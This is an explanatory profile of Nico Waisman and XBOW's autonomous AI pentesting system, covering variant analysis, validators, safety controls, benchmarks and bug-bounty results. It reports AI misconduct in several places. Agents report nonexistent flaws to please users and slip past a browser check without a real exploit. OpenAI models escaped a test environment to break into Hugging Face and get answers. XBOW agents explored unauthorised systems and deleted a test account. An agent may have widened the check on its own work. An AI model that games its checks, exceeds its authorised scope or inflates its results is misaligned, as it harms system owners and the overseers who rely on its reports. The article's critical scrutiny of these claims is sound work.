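# Nico Waisman on autonomous AI penetration testing and offensive security

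## Waisman's career and the work that AI now automates

Nico Waisman is an Argentine security researcher who leads security at XBOW, a company whose AI system performs penetration tests. A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attack on a computer system, meant to find flaws before a real attacker does. XBOW's customers name a web application and set the terms of the attack. The system then works alone for some hours and reports the flaws it finds. In 2025 the system reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws in companies' software, often for money.

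Waisman summarized his views in an interview with theCUBE (2026), a technology broadcaster, at that year's RSAC security conference in San Francisco. He argues that language models can now do the work of an expert penetration tester. He says they also report flaws that do not exist, because they tend to give answers that the user wants, so something other than the model has to check each finding. And since AI helps people write and attack software faster, he argues that defenders must also test at machine speed. These claims all help sell XBOW's product, an interest Waisman acknowledged in the interview, and most of the supporting figures come from the company.

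### Penetration tests and bug bounties

A commissioned test starts with a scope, which lists the systems that the testers may attack and the things they must not do. The testers then map the application, which for a website means finding its pages, its forms and the less visible addresses that its code calls. Next they look for places where the application trusts something a user can change. An online shop might show a customer's invoice at an address ending in 1041. A tester logged in as that customer changes the number to 1042 to see whether somebody else's invoice comes back. If it does, the tester has an exploit, a working method of using a flaw to do something the system should not allow. Few cases are this easy, and much of the skill is in guessing what the developers forgot or combining two minor flaws into a serious one.

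Waisman told theCUBE that a penetration test done by people takes about three weeks. The customer then gets a report that lists vulnerabilities and perhaps notes which features the testers looked at. It is hard to tell from such a report whether a feature with no listed vulnerabilities is secure or just wasn't tested thoroughly.

In a bug bounty programme, an organisation makes a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its systems. It pays for findings, whereas the buyer of a pentest pays for time. A bounty programme can run all year, unlike a commissioned test, but outsiders choose whether to take part and what to attack, so the dull parts of an application may get no attention. SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* names HackerOne and Bugcrowd as the major organisations in crowdsourced hacking. HackerOne hosts the programmes and ranks the people who report to them.

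Both arrangements need people who can think like an attacker, and the usual complaint is that there are too few of them. XBOW's *Closing the Gap Between Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* (2026) describes traditional tests as periodic and heavily dependent on scarce expertise. Waisman (2025) wrote in *From HackerOne's leaderboard to the NYSE Floor* that for years only large enterprises with big budgets and long timelines could get expert testing, and that a good test can still be slow, expensive and hard to schedule. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with XBOW* also describes a long reliance on human experts. Sequoia is an investor in XBOW, so all three accounts come from parties with an interest in the claim, and none gives figures for the number of testers or of firms that go without testing. The point about timing depends less on trusting these sources, because a company that changes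 its software every week and buys one test a year will spend most of that year running code that no tester has seen.

### From exploits to code queries

A SecurityWeek profile in the same series describes Waisman as a man with no formal training and no career plan who came up through Argentina's early hacking scene. His first long stretch of work was in offensive security. SC Media's *Nico Waisman*, a short biography, lists leadership posts at Immunity, a company in that field, and then at Cyxtera Technologies, which bought Immunity in 2018. It credits him as one of the driving forces behind the acquisition. He also taught government and commercial students in several countries and presented research at conferences such as Black Hat and Ekoparty.

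Waisman's exploit work seems to have shaped how he thinks about evidence. He told theCUBE that when he started, operating systems had almost no protections, and a researcher could go from finding a flaw to a working exploit in a couple of days. Then software grew more complex and its makers added mitigations, defences that make flaws harder to exploit. Flaws became harder to find and took longer to exploit. Anyone who worked through that change learned that an attacker may be unable to use a real flaw. Waisman now bases his case for offensive testing on the same point. He argues that security teams have too many tools producing too many warnings, and that the way to tell which ones matter is to show, in steps the customer can repeat, that an attacker could use the flaw.

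He went from Cyxtera to Semmle, a startup that had built a language for querying source code, now called CodeQL. In the talk *Variant analysis*, Sharad (2020), who led the language's engineering team, recalled that the idea had circulated in academic research for a long time before Semmle turned it into a product. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, bought Semmle in September 2019. Waisman moved into GitHub Security Lab, a research group that looks for flaws in open source software. The Network Search's *Nico Waisman* gives his title there as senior director, but that profile is machine-compiled, and no first-hand page confirms the title.

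### How variant analysis works

The lab's characteristic method was variant analysis, searching code for more instances of a known flaw pattern. Sharad says researchers used to do this with grep (a text-search program) and painstaking manual audits.

Suppose a researcher finds the following lines in a wireless card's driver. The example is invented, but the mistake is common.

```c
char name[32];
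unsigned char len = frame[1];
memcpy(name, frame + 2, len);
```

The driver receives a frame of data over the air, reads one byte of it as the length of a network's name, and copies that many bytes into a space that holds 32. The sender chooses the value of that byte, which can be as high as 255. A value of 255 makes the driver write 223 bytes past the end of the space, over whatever the program keeps next to it. That may crash the machine or, if the sender chooses the bytes carefully, let them run code on it. The fix is one line before the copy that checks `len` and stops if it is greater than 32.

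Other drivers probably contain the same mistake, but text search is a poor way to find it. A search for `memcpy` returns every copy operation, safe or unsafe, while a search for the exact line misses a driver that has the same mistake but names the variable `size`. CodeQL instead turns the code into a database of facts about the program's structure, such as which functions call which and where each value comes from and goes. GitHub explains that researchers can query it much like any other database.

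The researcher can now write the flaw as a pattern. The query defines a source (any byte from the network), a sink (the argument that sets how many bytes `memcpy` copies) and a barrier (a comparison with a safe upper limit). It then searches for every path a value can take from a source to a sink without passing through a barrier. Practitioners call this taint tracking, and GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) teaches it to newcomers as part of security research with the tool.

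Once the query finds the original flaw, running it on other code takes little effort. GitHub's *Multi-repository variant analysis* (2023) describes a feature that runs one query over many repositories, where projects keep their code. GitHub's CodeQL team often runs queries over thousands of repositories, according to GitHub's *CodeQL team uses AI to power vulnerability detection in code* (2023).

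A person then has to read the matches, and some will be wrong. The length check may be in another function that the query failed to connect with this one, or the space may hold 256 bytes, which a one-byte length can never overflow. If a match looks correct, the researcher still has to show that an attacker can reach the code, typically by building the malicious frame and sending it to a test machine.

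Some real cases follow this course closely. In 2018 Man Yue Mo, a researcher at Semmle, started from a flaw that Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero had found in Ghostscript, a program that processes documents, and found another. Mo then found three more with a query for missing type checks, and wrote a separate post on building an exploit for one of those three. GitHub Security Lab's *Research*, an archive of the group's posts, describes this work. It also includes a case much like the invented example above: Kevin Backhouse used CodeQL to look for calls to `bcopy`, another copying function, where the size might be negative, and found flaws in Apple's code for starting a computer over a network.

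Waisman did this work himself as well as managing it. His GitHub Security Lab post *Anatomy of a Coffee Bean* describes how he found wireless vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and then variants of them, with the help of CodeQL. Another post, from 2020, covers a joint effort with CERT, which coordinates responses to security flaws, to automate the repair of a single vulnerability. The lab introduced it as an account of finding ways to scale its vulnerability hunting and help others do the same. Waisman was interested in scale several years before he had a language model to apply to it.

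The tool's owner compiled the archive, and most of its entries are successes, although Backhouse did publish an audit of the program Fail2ban that found nothing. The archive doesn't include a count of the false matches that people discarded. Some outside support for the method comes from Cuesta (2019), whose post for the security firm SensePost, *The power of variant analysis (Semmle QL) CVE-2019-15937 and CVE-2019-15938*, reported two flaws found this way. The codes in the title are the flaws' entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

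CodeQL automated the search for flaws, but people still had to think of what to search for, because a query finds only what its writer thought to describe. They also had to prove that a match was an exploitable flaw. AI began to take over part of the describing in 2023, when GitHub used it to generate models of which functions count as sinks. The queries then missed fewer flaws, and running them on important repositories revealed a new one in Gradle, a tool for building software. More recently, GitHub announced 24 vulnerabilities in Android software that its researchers found with an open source AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal.

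### Lyft, de Moor and XBOW

By March 2021, Waisman had moved into defence at Lyft, the ride-hailing company. Security Conversations' *Nico Waisman, Head of Privacy & Security, Lyft* (2021) introduced him as a veteran of 20 years in offensive research. SC Media gives his title at Lyft as chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security, and says he ran the programmes that protected customers' personal information. A CISO receives the warnings and pentest reports and has to decide what to fix first. Waisman later wrote that most of the CISOs he talks to have plenty of motivation but too little bandwidth, a complaint that XBOW's marketing addresses.

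Waisman joined XBOW through Oege de Moor, the company's founder and chief executive. De Moor had been a professor of computer science at Oxford before founding Semmle, and at GitHub he created the coding assistant Copilot, according to Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*. When de Moor left GitHub, he called Waisman and proposed a platform for fully autonomous security testing. Waisman recalls the idea as "equal parts visionary and impossible", and says he agreed at once. He often jokes that de Moor built the problem so that XBOW could fix it. He takes the joke back immediately, but the business case is real because assistants like Copilot produce more code that needs testing.

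XBOW was about two years old in March 2026, which puts its start in 2024, the year Waisman took his job there, according to The Network Search. The Network Search calls him head of security, SC Media calls him chief security officer, and XBOW's own *Leadership* page lists him as CISO. His exact title probably matters less than his work, because SC Media also reports that he leads development of the product's offensive capabilities, which means he helps build the product he describes. Waisman thanks the investors Sequoia and Altimeter by name. The Network Search reports that XBOW raised $20 million but doesn't say when or from whom.

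XBOW set out to automate more than CodeQL did. Its agents attack running web applications, and they are supposed to decide where to look as well as demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited. Waisman told theCUBE that the founders began recording the hacking ability of language models in the ChatGPT 3.5 era and thought at first that they were a year away from anything good enough to show a customer. Three months later the models were solving capture-the-flag exercises, the puzzles human hackers train on. XBOW still employs human hackers, and Waisman's team spends much of its time steering the models with prompts, coordinating each test and, most important, he says, building the checks on what the agents report.

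## How XBOW checks and restrains its agents

In *The Road to Top 1*, his June 2025 account of XBOW's HackerOne campaign, Waisman wrote that AI can find a broad range of vulnerabilities, but that precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is often the harder problem. A tool that flags dozens of irrelevant issues can create more work than it saves. He attributes many false positives, or reports of flaws that do not exist, to the models' tendency to try to please users.

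Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW and a professor at New York University, has a statistical explanation. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) compared looking for flaws to using a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Exploitable flaws are rare too, so an agent that probes thousands of pages and forms can report many more false flaws than real ones, even if it is seldom wrong about any one page or form.

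Letting the model run commands to test its own guess doesn't solve this. Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that reported reading a server's password file. It had read its own machine's password file instead, because of a quoting mistake in its command.

### From task to confirmed flaw

XBOW divides the work among thousands of short-lived agents, each with a narrow objective, and a coordinator that runs for the whole test (Ziegler, 2026, *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*). Each agent starts fresh, so one agent's early mistake doesn't mislead the next. Waisman says the coordination also keeps agents from interfering with each other, and that XBOW can use one model for exploring a site, another for a particular kind of attack and another for safety.

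Fresh starts improve an agent's chance of success. A hypothetical agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step attack in about 36% of its attempts. With five independent attempts, it would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The extra attempts are only useful if something can identify the one that worked, and XBOW uses validators for that.

When an agent reports a suspected flaw, a validator tests it. If the test confirms the flaw, it becomes a finding. Otherwise, the agent is told that it was wrong and should keep looking.

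Waisman's first example is cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. The agent supplies an address where a harmless test script should run, and the validator opens it in an automated browser to check whether the script runs. His other example is SQL injection, where an attacker sends commands to a database through an ordinary input such as a search box. To prove this flaw, the agent has to make the database pause, so nobody has to copy customer data. In Dolan-Gavitt's version, the agent supplies two requests that should cause delays of different lengths, and XBOW's own code sends them and measures the difference.

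Waisman says this gives as much confidence as extracting the data would. That may be slightly generous, because a server can be slow for other reasons. Dolan-Gavitt also lists database checks of this general kind, which don't need the target's cooperation, among those with somewhat more false positives.

With a validator in place, a wrong guess uses some of XBOW's computing time but needn't affect the customer. Waisman discussed this in an interview on the podcast Application Security Weekly. SC Media's *Finding Large Bounties with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the interview by noting that XBOW even welcomes hallucinations. XBOW's summary of the interview, published under the same title, reports his argument that unfounded guesses send agents down unusual paths, some of which lead to unknown flaws. His colleagues gave the more technical talks that year. Waisman's recap *Black Hat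 & DEF CON* (2025) credits the Black Hat talk to Dolan-Gavitt and a planned DEF CON talk on the bug bounty work to Diego Jurado Pallarés and Joel Noguera.

### Ordinary code or a second model

Some validators are ordinary code and others use a language model. Code works when a program can recognise the proof, such as by checking whether a script ran. It works less well for judging whether one customer should be able to see another's invoice, because the same response could be correct in a different application.

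Dolan-Gavitt prefers to use code rather than AI wherever code can do the job. Simply asking a model whether a flaw was real gave very high false-positive rates, he said, so his team has the agent supply evidence and checks it without AI. The most robust check uses a canary, a long random string planted where an attacker shouldn't be able to reach it, such as in another user's private profile. Guessing the string is practically impossible, so an agent that returns it must have reached it. But planting canaries requires the owner's cooperation, which a bug bounty hunter usually lacks.

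Checks written in code can also have gaps. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases where an agent got past the browser check without finding a flaw. In one, the check failed to confirm what kind of address it was opening, and the agent submitted an address that was itself a script. The script ran and the check passed, although the script had not exploited any flaw in the website.

Repeated attempts make such gaps more serious. In one project, XBOW attacked each application 100 times for each kind of flaw. If a validator wrongly passed 1% of false claims at random, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 false claims got through. But once somebody notices a gap in code, they can close it for good.

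A stricter check can reject real flaws. To prove that an attacker can read files on a server, XBOW could accept a request that returns one well-known system file, or it could demand a script that fetches any file by name. Demanding the script lets through fewer false positives but rejects some real flaws. A low false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of a good validator unless one also knows what real flaws it rejected.

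NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Dolan-Gavitt as hoping he had given his audience "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" when the models report a vulnerability. In his slides, he adds that this may change, citing Google's and OpenAI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he attributes to models checking their own work.

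XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* goes further, arguing that even a model that reasoned perfectly could not validate flaws, because it would have no direct access to what happened on the real system. This seems wrong for a model with tools, which can send a request and read a clock as well as a script can. Dolan-Gavitt describes failures in how models set up and interpret their tests, and better models could improve at both. His argument is stronger because it rests on how models perform now.

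Work outside XBOW gives some support for separating discovery from proof. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a research system that looks for flaws in source code. A model first judges whether an attacker with realistic abilities could exploit each candidate flaw, and the system then builds a temporary environment and runs the exploit there. In tests on projects including OpenSSL and WordPress, this approach found previously unknown vulnerabilities and substantially reduced false positives.

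### How often the reports are wrong

XBOW's staff have described its false positive rate in three ways. In the 2025 CyberScoop article *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor put it at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. In March 2026, Waisman told theCUBE that validators reduce false positives to "a really small amount", and Ziegler wrote that there were zero. XBOW also claimed zero in the title of its webinar *200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives*, but wrote "near-zero" in the description.

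These statements may describe different things. De Moor's range could describe what comes out of the validators before staff review it, since he stressed that XBOW had validated every bug it sent to HackerOne. Waisman gave no number, so his phrase could mean one false report in a thousand or one in twenty. Ziegler's zero could be a count, but he also says that XBOW reports only issues that survive testing. If a flaw counts as real because it survived the test, the rate is zero by definition, however bad the test is. A canary can also mislead. Dolan-Gavitt notes that many applications for home storage devices intentionally let users read any file on the server, so an agent can fetch the canary string where no flaw exists.

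The best outside figure for XBOW's false positives comes from *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, by Carettoni and Trummer of the consultancy Doyensec. In March and April 2026, Doyensec ran XBOW and a rival product from Aikido on two randomly chosen open source web applications, then checked every finding by hand. One of XBOW's 32 findings (3%) was false, compared with two of Aikido's 51. Aikido paid for the study and had a say in whether to publish it, but XBOW did slightly better on this measure.

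A single false report is enough to show that the false-positive rate is not zero, but 32 findings are too few to estimate it precisely. The true rate could be anywhere between about 0.1% and 16%, and that range assumes the findings were independent, when seven of XBOW's shared one root cause. It is also hard to know how much credit the validators deserve, because XBOW delivered one report five days after the test ended, with inconsistent totals, and Carettoni and Trummer could not tell whether this was due to a software bug or to someone editing the report.

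They disagreed with XBOW more often about severity. Of its 31 real findings, they lowered the severity of nine and raised that of one. Aikido's product did about as badly. These disagreements matter for Waisman's argument that proof of exploitation makes real flaws stand out among too many warnings. Making a database pause proves that a flaw exists, but the customer still has to work out how serious it is.

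Outsiders could verify a very low false-positive rate only if XBOW released every finding that passed a validator, before staff review, sorted by type of flaw and product version. They would then label each finding real or false. If they found no false reports among 300 independent findings, they could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%. They would also need a sample of rejected claims to see how many real flaws the validators discard. The outcomes of XBOW's reports on HackerOne can't replace this data, because staff had already reviewed the reports and some programmes exclude certain kinds of real flaw.

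### Flaws that depend on what an application is for

Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws these tools find vary widely in impact but are relatively easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. Dolan-Gavitt's figures fit that description, since just over half of the 174 vulnerabilities his team reported in publicly available software were cross-site scripting, which a browser can check.

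In the same article, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins raised the deeper problem of business-logic flaws, which are loopholes in a workflow. An online shop might, for instance, let a customer claim the same refund twice. Each request looks normal and nothing breaks, so an agent could recognize the flaw only if it knew what the shop's owner intended.

XBOW largely accepted this in 2025. Dolan-Gavitt listed business logic among the things inherently hard to validate automatically, although an agent had bypassed access controls in Redmine, a project management program, after people planted canaries by hand. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025) wrote that automating routine work would free human testers for the application-specific bugs that matter most. He was more hopeful in the Application Security Weekly interview, where he discussed the growing role of reasoning models in finding logic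 flaws.

Losada Pita (2026) reported in *Tales from the Trace* that XBOW had found two previously unknown access-control flaws in Spree, an open source framework for online shops. Spree's developers have since patched both. The flaws were insecure direct object references (IDORs), which can let a user open someone else's invoice, for example, by changing the invoice number.

In *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*, Muñoz (2026) explains how XBOW now validates such flaws. In the first version, a model listed arguments for and against a suspected flaw and then decided. That worked better than he expected, but the model lacked information about how the application should behave. XBOW then added agents that log in under different roles, such as administrator and ordinary user, and use the application normally while recording what each role can do. The validator now compares a suspected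 flaw with those records. XBOW also added testing with several accounts at once.

Muñoz says false positives dropped significantly but gives no rate. He also says that code cannot settle these cases, so a model now judges another model's findings. Less than three months earlier, Ziegler had said that deterministic logic decides what is real, which can't be true of this part of the product.

Carettoni and Trummer offer modest independent evidence that tools like XBOW can now find more than ordinary code can confirm. XBOW's reports included broken access control in one application and a logic error in the other, even though the product could not yet test with more than one user.

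Prins's objection still holds for much of business logic. Access control is probably the easiest part to automate, because an agent can infer many of the rules by watching what each role can do. But an agent wouldn't learn by watching that a shop should pay a refund only once. And if the normal pages already show a user too much, the agents may record the leak as normal behaviour. In March 2026 Waisman still thought that models could not fully replace the creativity of human hackers.

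### Controls outside the model

Agents that can exploit flaws can also do damage. In July 2026, in XBOW's *The OpenAI and Hugging Face Incident*, Waisman argued that telling an agent to be safe means trusting it to police itself, so the controls have to sit outside it. An agent that only has to make a database pause to prove a flaw doesn't need to take anything from it, so the choice of proof also reduces the risk. XBOW has a separate model review each action before it reaches the target. All traffic passes through a proxy, a program that logs every packet and blocks anything outside the domains the customer has authorised.

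According to XBOW's safety guide, a reviewing model considers the intent and effect of each command, and fixed rules provide a second check in case it misjudges a command. "Outside the model" therefore means outside the attacking model, since the first reviewer is another model. The guide also says that XBOW shuts down an agent that repeatedly proposes unsafe actions.

Customers can read the full record, including which attacks XBOW tried on each address. This partly answers Waisman's complaint that human pentest reports leave coverage unclear. As a safety measure, though, the record mostly helps people understand damage after it has happened.

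Waisman was responding to OpenAI's disclosure that models in a test of hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. He added that an early version of XBOW's own tool for assessing a flaw's impact, running in a lab with its safety controls off, had moved into connected systems that nobody had told it to explore. He concluded that "the problem isn’t the model" and blamed the lack of a system around it.

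Both events give him some support. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that OpenAI had run the models without the guardrails that might normally limit cyberattacks. But OpenAI had put the models in an isolated environment, and they got out of it. One of them, then unreleased, had also escaped its test environments on other occasions. Waisman writes that XBOW has measured more aggression with every recent model release. If controls hold one model but not the next, the model seems to be part of the problem. His practical advice still holds, because he also tells builders to expect agents to attack the proxy and the sandbox, but controls then have to improve as fast as the models do.

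In Carettoni and Trummer's study, XBOW's agents disabled a login method and deleted the test account while testing Fider, an application for collecting user feedback. The server stopped responding twice, probably from overload, and the application sent more than 4,800 emails. The agents did this to the system they had permission to test, so a block on outside domains would not have helped. The review of individual actions should have caught at least the deletion. A month earlier, Ziegler had written that XBOW does not run an action it cannot verify as safe.

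In XBOW's defense, its support staff had recommended an administrator account, which gives an agent more to break, and the testers left the rate limits at their defaults. XBOW's test of the other application ran smoothly. But Aikido's product also tested Fider with an administrator account and caused no such interruptions.

XBOW's current safety guide lists account changes among the actions the reviewing model should block, and describes an automatic pause when a target stops responding. In separate advice on protecting targets, XBOW warns customers that testing "can trigger real consequences" and recommends dedicated test accounts with only the privileges they need. Repeating the Fider test would be a simple way to check how well the current controls work.

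## Results against human experts and on live systems

XBOW first measured its system against human testers in the summer of 2024. It paid several penetration-testing firms to write 104 small web applications, each with a hidden string called a flag that a tester could get only by exploiting a flaw. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) reports that five testers from leading firms had 40 hours to capture as many flags as they could, and that XBOW attempted the same set without help.

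XBOW and the principal tester, Federico Muttis, who had more than 20 years' experience, each solved 88 challenges (85%). The staff tester solved 59%, and the two senior testers and the junior tester also finished behind XBOW. Together, the five human testers solved 91 challenges (87.5%), so the other four solved only three that Muttis did not.

XBOW took 28 minutes. If Muttis used his full 40 hours, he averaged about 27 minutes per captured flag, so XBOW finished the whole set in roughly the time he needed for one. Much of the difference probably comes from running many attempts at once, which a person can't do. De Moor doesn't say how many copies of the system ran in parallel, how many tries each challenge got or what the computing cost.

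Waisman wanted numbers like these because of his time as a CISO. In *XBOW validation benchmarks* (2024), he complained that he had always struggled to tell which security products did what their vendors claimed, and that AI had made the problem worse. XBOW gave the outside firms only a list of flaw types and let them design the challenges. A strength of the test is that the challenges were new, so no model could have memorised the answers. But XBOW chose the flaw types, hired the testers, ran its own system and published the scores.

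Capture-the-flag exercises leave out much of a tester's job. Everyone who attempts one knows that the application has a flaw and that a flag will prove it. On a customer's site, a tester may look through hundreds of pages with nothing wrong in them and has to decide when to give up. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) write that XBOW's set of exercises also lacks reconnaissance, active defences and attacks across several machines. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Ethiack, a vendor in the same market, argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* that current benchmarks give limited guidance on which agents will do best against real targets.

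Muttis did beat XBOW on the hardest challenges, and de Moor attributed this to the creativity and understanding of context those challenges require. *Mako* (2026), a paper on another hacking system, counts only 8 hard challenges in the set, along with 45 easy and 51 medium ones, so Muttis could have led by a single challenge.

XBOW published the challenges in November 2024, and Waisman asked AI developers to keep them out of their training data. Dhakal and colleagues later tested Codex, OpenAI's general coding assistant, on the challenges without adding any hacking software. Codex solved an average of 67% with GPT-5, 80% with GPT-5.2 and 92% with GPT-5.5. The researchers planted a new flag for every attempt so that a model couldn't repeat a memorised one, but it might still have learned how the public challenges work.

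These results make XBOW's 2024 score of 85% look rather good. XBOW used models older than GPT-5, so its own software probably contributed a lot, unless it had many more attempts than Codex did. By mid-2026, an ordinary coding assistant could score higher for about 67 cents a challenge, and the set had become so easy that it could no longer distinguish one good hacking product from another.

### The HackerOne campaign

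After the benchmark, XBOW looked for unknown flaws in open source web applications, with access to their code. In his account for XBOW, Waisman recalls that people in the security community asked how the system would do on live sites whose code it couldn't see. HackerOne offered a huge variety of targets, some running 30-year-old technology, and their owners would judge the reports. Waisman also told theCUBE that XBOW needed to show the market that AI could find vulnerabilities, and that a good way to do so was to go where the hackers were.

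HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of possible targets, far more than XBOW had the resources to attack. XBOW's staff used language models and some manual work to turn each programme's rules into a list of permitted sites. This sometimes failed, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. XBOW then built a scoring system that ranked sites by signals such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable addresses. It also compared pages and screenshots to avoid attacking several copies of the same site.

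Waisman's claim that XBOW needs no human input therefore seems to apply only to the attacks. People helped choose the targets, and they reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools requires. Ziegler later said this review was for compliance, while de Moor told CyberScoop that people validated the findings.

XBOW reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking in June 2025 and first place worldwide for the second quarter. On 18 August, Waisman announced that XBOW would stop pursuing rank. He considered the question of whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one "decisively answered", and wanted to focus on testing customers' software before release. XBOW would still use HackerOne to try out its most experimental features.

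### What happened to the reports

Waisman's June account gives the number of reports as nearly 1,060, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Reports | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The owner accepted the flaw and fixed it |
| Triaged | 303 | The owner accepted the flaw but had not fixed it |
| New | 33 | Nobody had assessed the report |
| Pending | 125 | The owner had yet to finish its review |
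| Duplicate | 208 | The owner already had a report of the flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The owner saw nothing that it needed to act on |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report was invalid or outside the rules |

The outcomes add up to 1,044, and Waisman doesn't account for the rest. Owners had accepted 433 reports (those resolved or triaged), about 41%.

In the same post, Waisman wrote that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real, actionable problem, but his own figures contradict this. Owners had not yet decided on 158 reports, and another 245 had ended up as informative or not applicable. XBOW's staff had withdrawn most of the not-applicable reports.

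The other 59% could still include real flaws. A duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and an owner can close a real flaw as informative because the programme excludes it. Waisman says many of XBOW's informative reports came from programmes that excluded flaws in other companies' software, or whole classes of flaw such as cache poisoning, where an attacker gets a site to store a harmful page and serve it to other visitors.

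Leaving out the undecided reports gives a fairer acceptance rate. Owners accepted 49% of the 886 reports that had an outcome. Adding duplicates to the accepted reports raises this to 72%, although some duplicates may have repeated reports that the owner had dismissed. The remaining 28% could be real flaws outside the rules or mistakes, and XBOW has not published a breakdown.

Waisman writes that over the previous 90 days, programme owners had classified 54 of XBOW's vulnerabilities as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low. The total of 885 is about twice the number of accepted reports for the whole campaign, so the severity ratings must include reports that owners had not accepted, and they don't show how many critical flaws XBOW found.

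Waisman also says that around 45% of the findings were awaiting resolution, and cites this as a sign of their volume and impact. The figure is correct only if it includes the triaged reports, most of which, he says elsewhere in the post, came from disclosure programmes that acknowledged the problem but did not fix it. Owners may have left problems unfixed because they considered them unimportant.

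### Objections to the ranking

Prins, the HackerOne co-founder, told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He compared XBOW to hackers who make a living from many small bugs. He put its HackerOne impact score at around 17 on a scale of 1 to 50, which he took as a sign of low- and medium-severity findings. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at XBOW's profile and saw mostly "surface material".

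De Moor disagreed and promised more complex examples, which XBOW published in July. In *Beyond the Bands*, Muñoz (2025) described a critical flaw that let an attacker run code on a server. Four days later, in *Another Byte Bites the Dust*, Muñoz (2025) explained how XBOW turned a minor flaw into a way to read any file on a server, one byte at a time. Ziegler later described what seems to be the same attack as a chain of 48 steps. These cases show that XBOW could find serious flaws, but the company chose which cases to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often it found them. About two thirds of the severity ratings were medium or low, which fits Prins's description fairly well.

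Other critics objected to ranking a company against individuals. Prins said XBOW had several people and venture capital behind it. HackerOne began to rank companies separately. I think the objection is fair.

A leaderboard adds up points, so a company that can attack thousands of sites at once may rank first without matching the best individual researchers on any single site. First place is good evidence of high output but weaker evidence for Waisman's conclusion that an AI can "perform at the highest level of security research".

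De Moor told CyberScoop that the campaign had also earned less in bounties than the system cost to run, but that he expected cheaper computing to change this. XBOW's choice of programmes may partly explain the loss, since most of the triaged reports went to disclosure programmes, which usually pay nothing.

### Critical flaws at Microsoft

XBOW's best evidence of impact came in 2026, when Waisman announced three flaws that let an outsider run code on Microsoft's servers (*Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW*, 2026). One was in a pricing system for Microsoft devices and two were in Bing Images. XBOW found them without seeing the source code. Microsoft rated all three critical, at 9.8 out of 10, and credited XBOW. A public listing by stack.watch, *Microsoft Bing Images Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), confirms that one of the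 Bing flaws allowed remote code execution and dates it to 19 March.

In XBOW's *A Shell Is Worth a Thousand Images*, Waisman describes how the company's AI agent found flaws in Bing. Bing lets people search with a picture, and its servers will fetch the picture from a web address. Many testers would have moved on, because the feature is meant to do this. XBOW's agent noticed an odd server error after the fetch and ran dozens of experiments to work out which program was processing the image. It eventually made that program run harmless commands with full control of the machine. Waisman credits the agent's persistence, and says the findings put XBOW in the top ten of Microsoft's bounty leaderboard, where it was the only AI.

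He also says that there was no human in the loop, but his account leaves this uncertain. The validator was built to recognise output from a Linux machine, and some of Bing's servers ran Windows, so it nearly recorded a successful attack as a failure. Waisman writes that "the investigation widened" the validator to recognise Windows output, without saying who or what changed it. It may have been an employee, in which case a person helped, or the agent, which would then have altered the check on its own work.

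Waisman called the discoveries the first time an autonomous AI had found critical vulnerabilities in Microsoft's cloud. Outsiders can't easily check this, because people who report flaws don't have to disclose which tools they used. Soon after, in May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) announced that the company's own AI system had also helped researchers find 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical.

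### Agents and professionals on the same network

The best independent comparison of AI agents with people is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't involve XBOW. It tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI, had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. They paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours, and scored each flaw for severity and technical difficulty.

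The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten people. It scored higher than the winner on severity (54 against 44) and lower on difficulty (41 against 67). Nine of its 11 reports (82%) were valid, while eight of the ten people made no false reports. In one false report, ARTEMIS reported a successful login because a page loaded normally after the attempt, but the site had only sent it back to the login page.

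ARTEMIS had particular trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten people took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the page and moved on. But ARTEMIS used the command line to get into an old server that the people gave up on because their modern browsers rejected its encryption.

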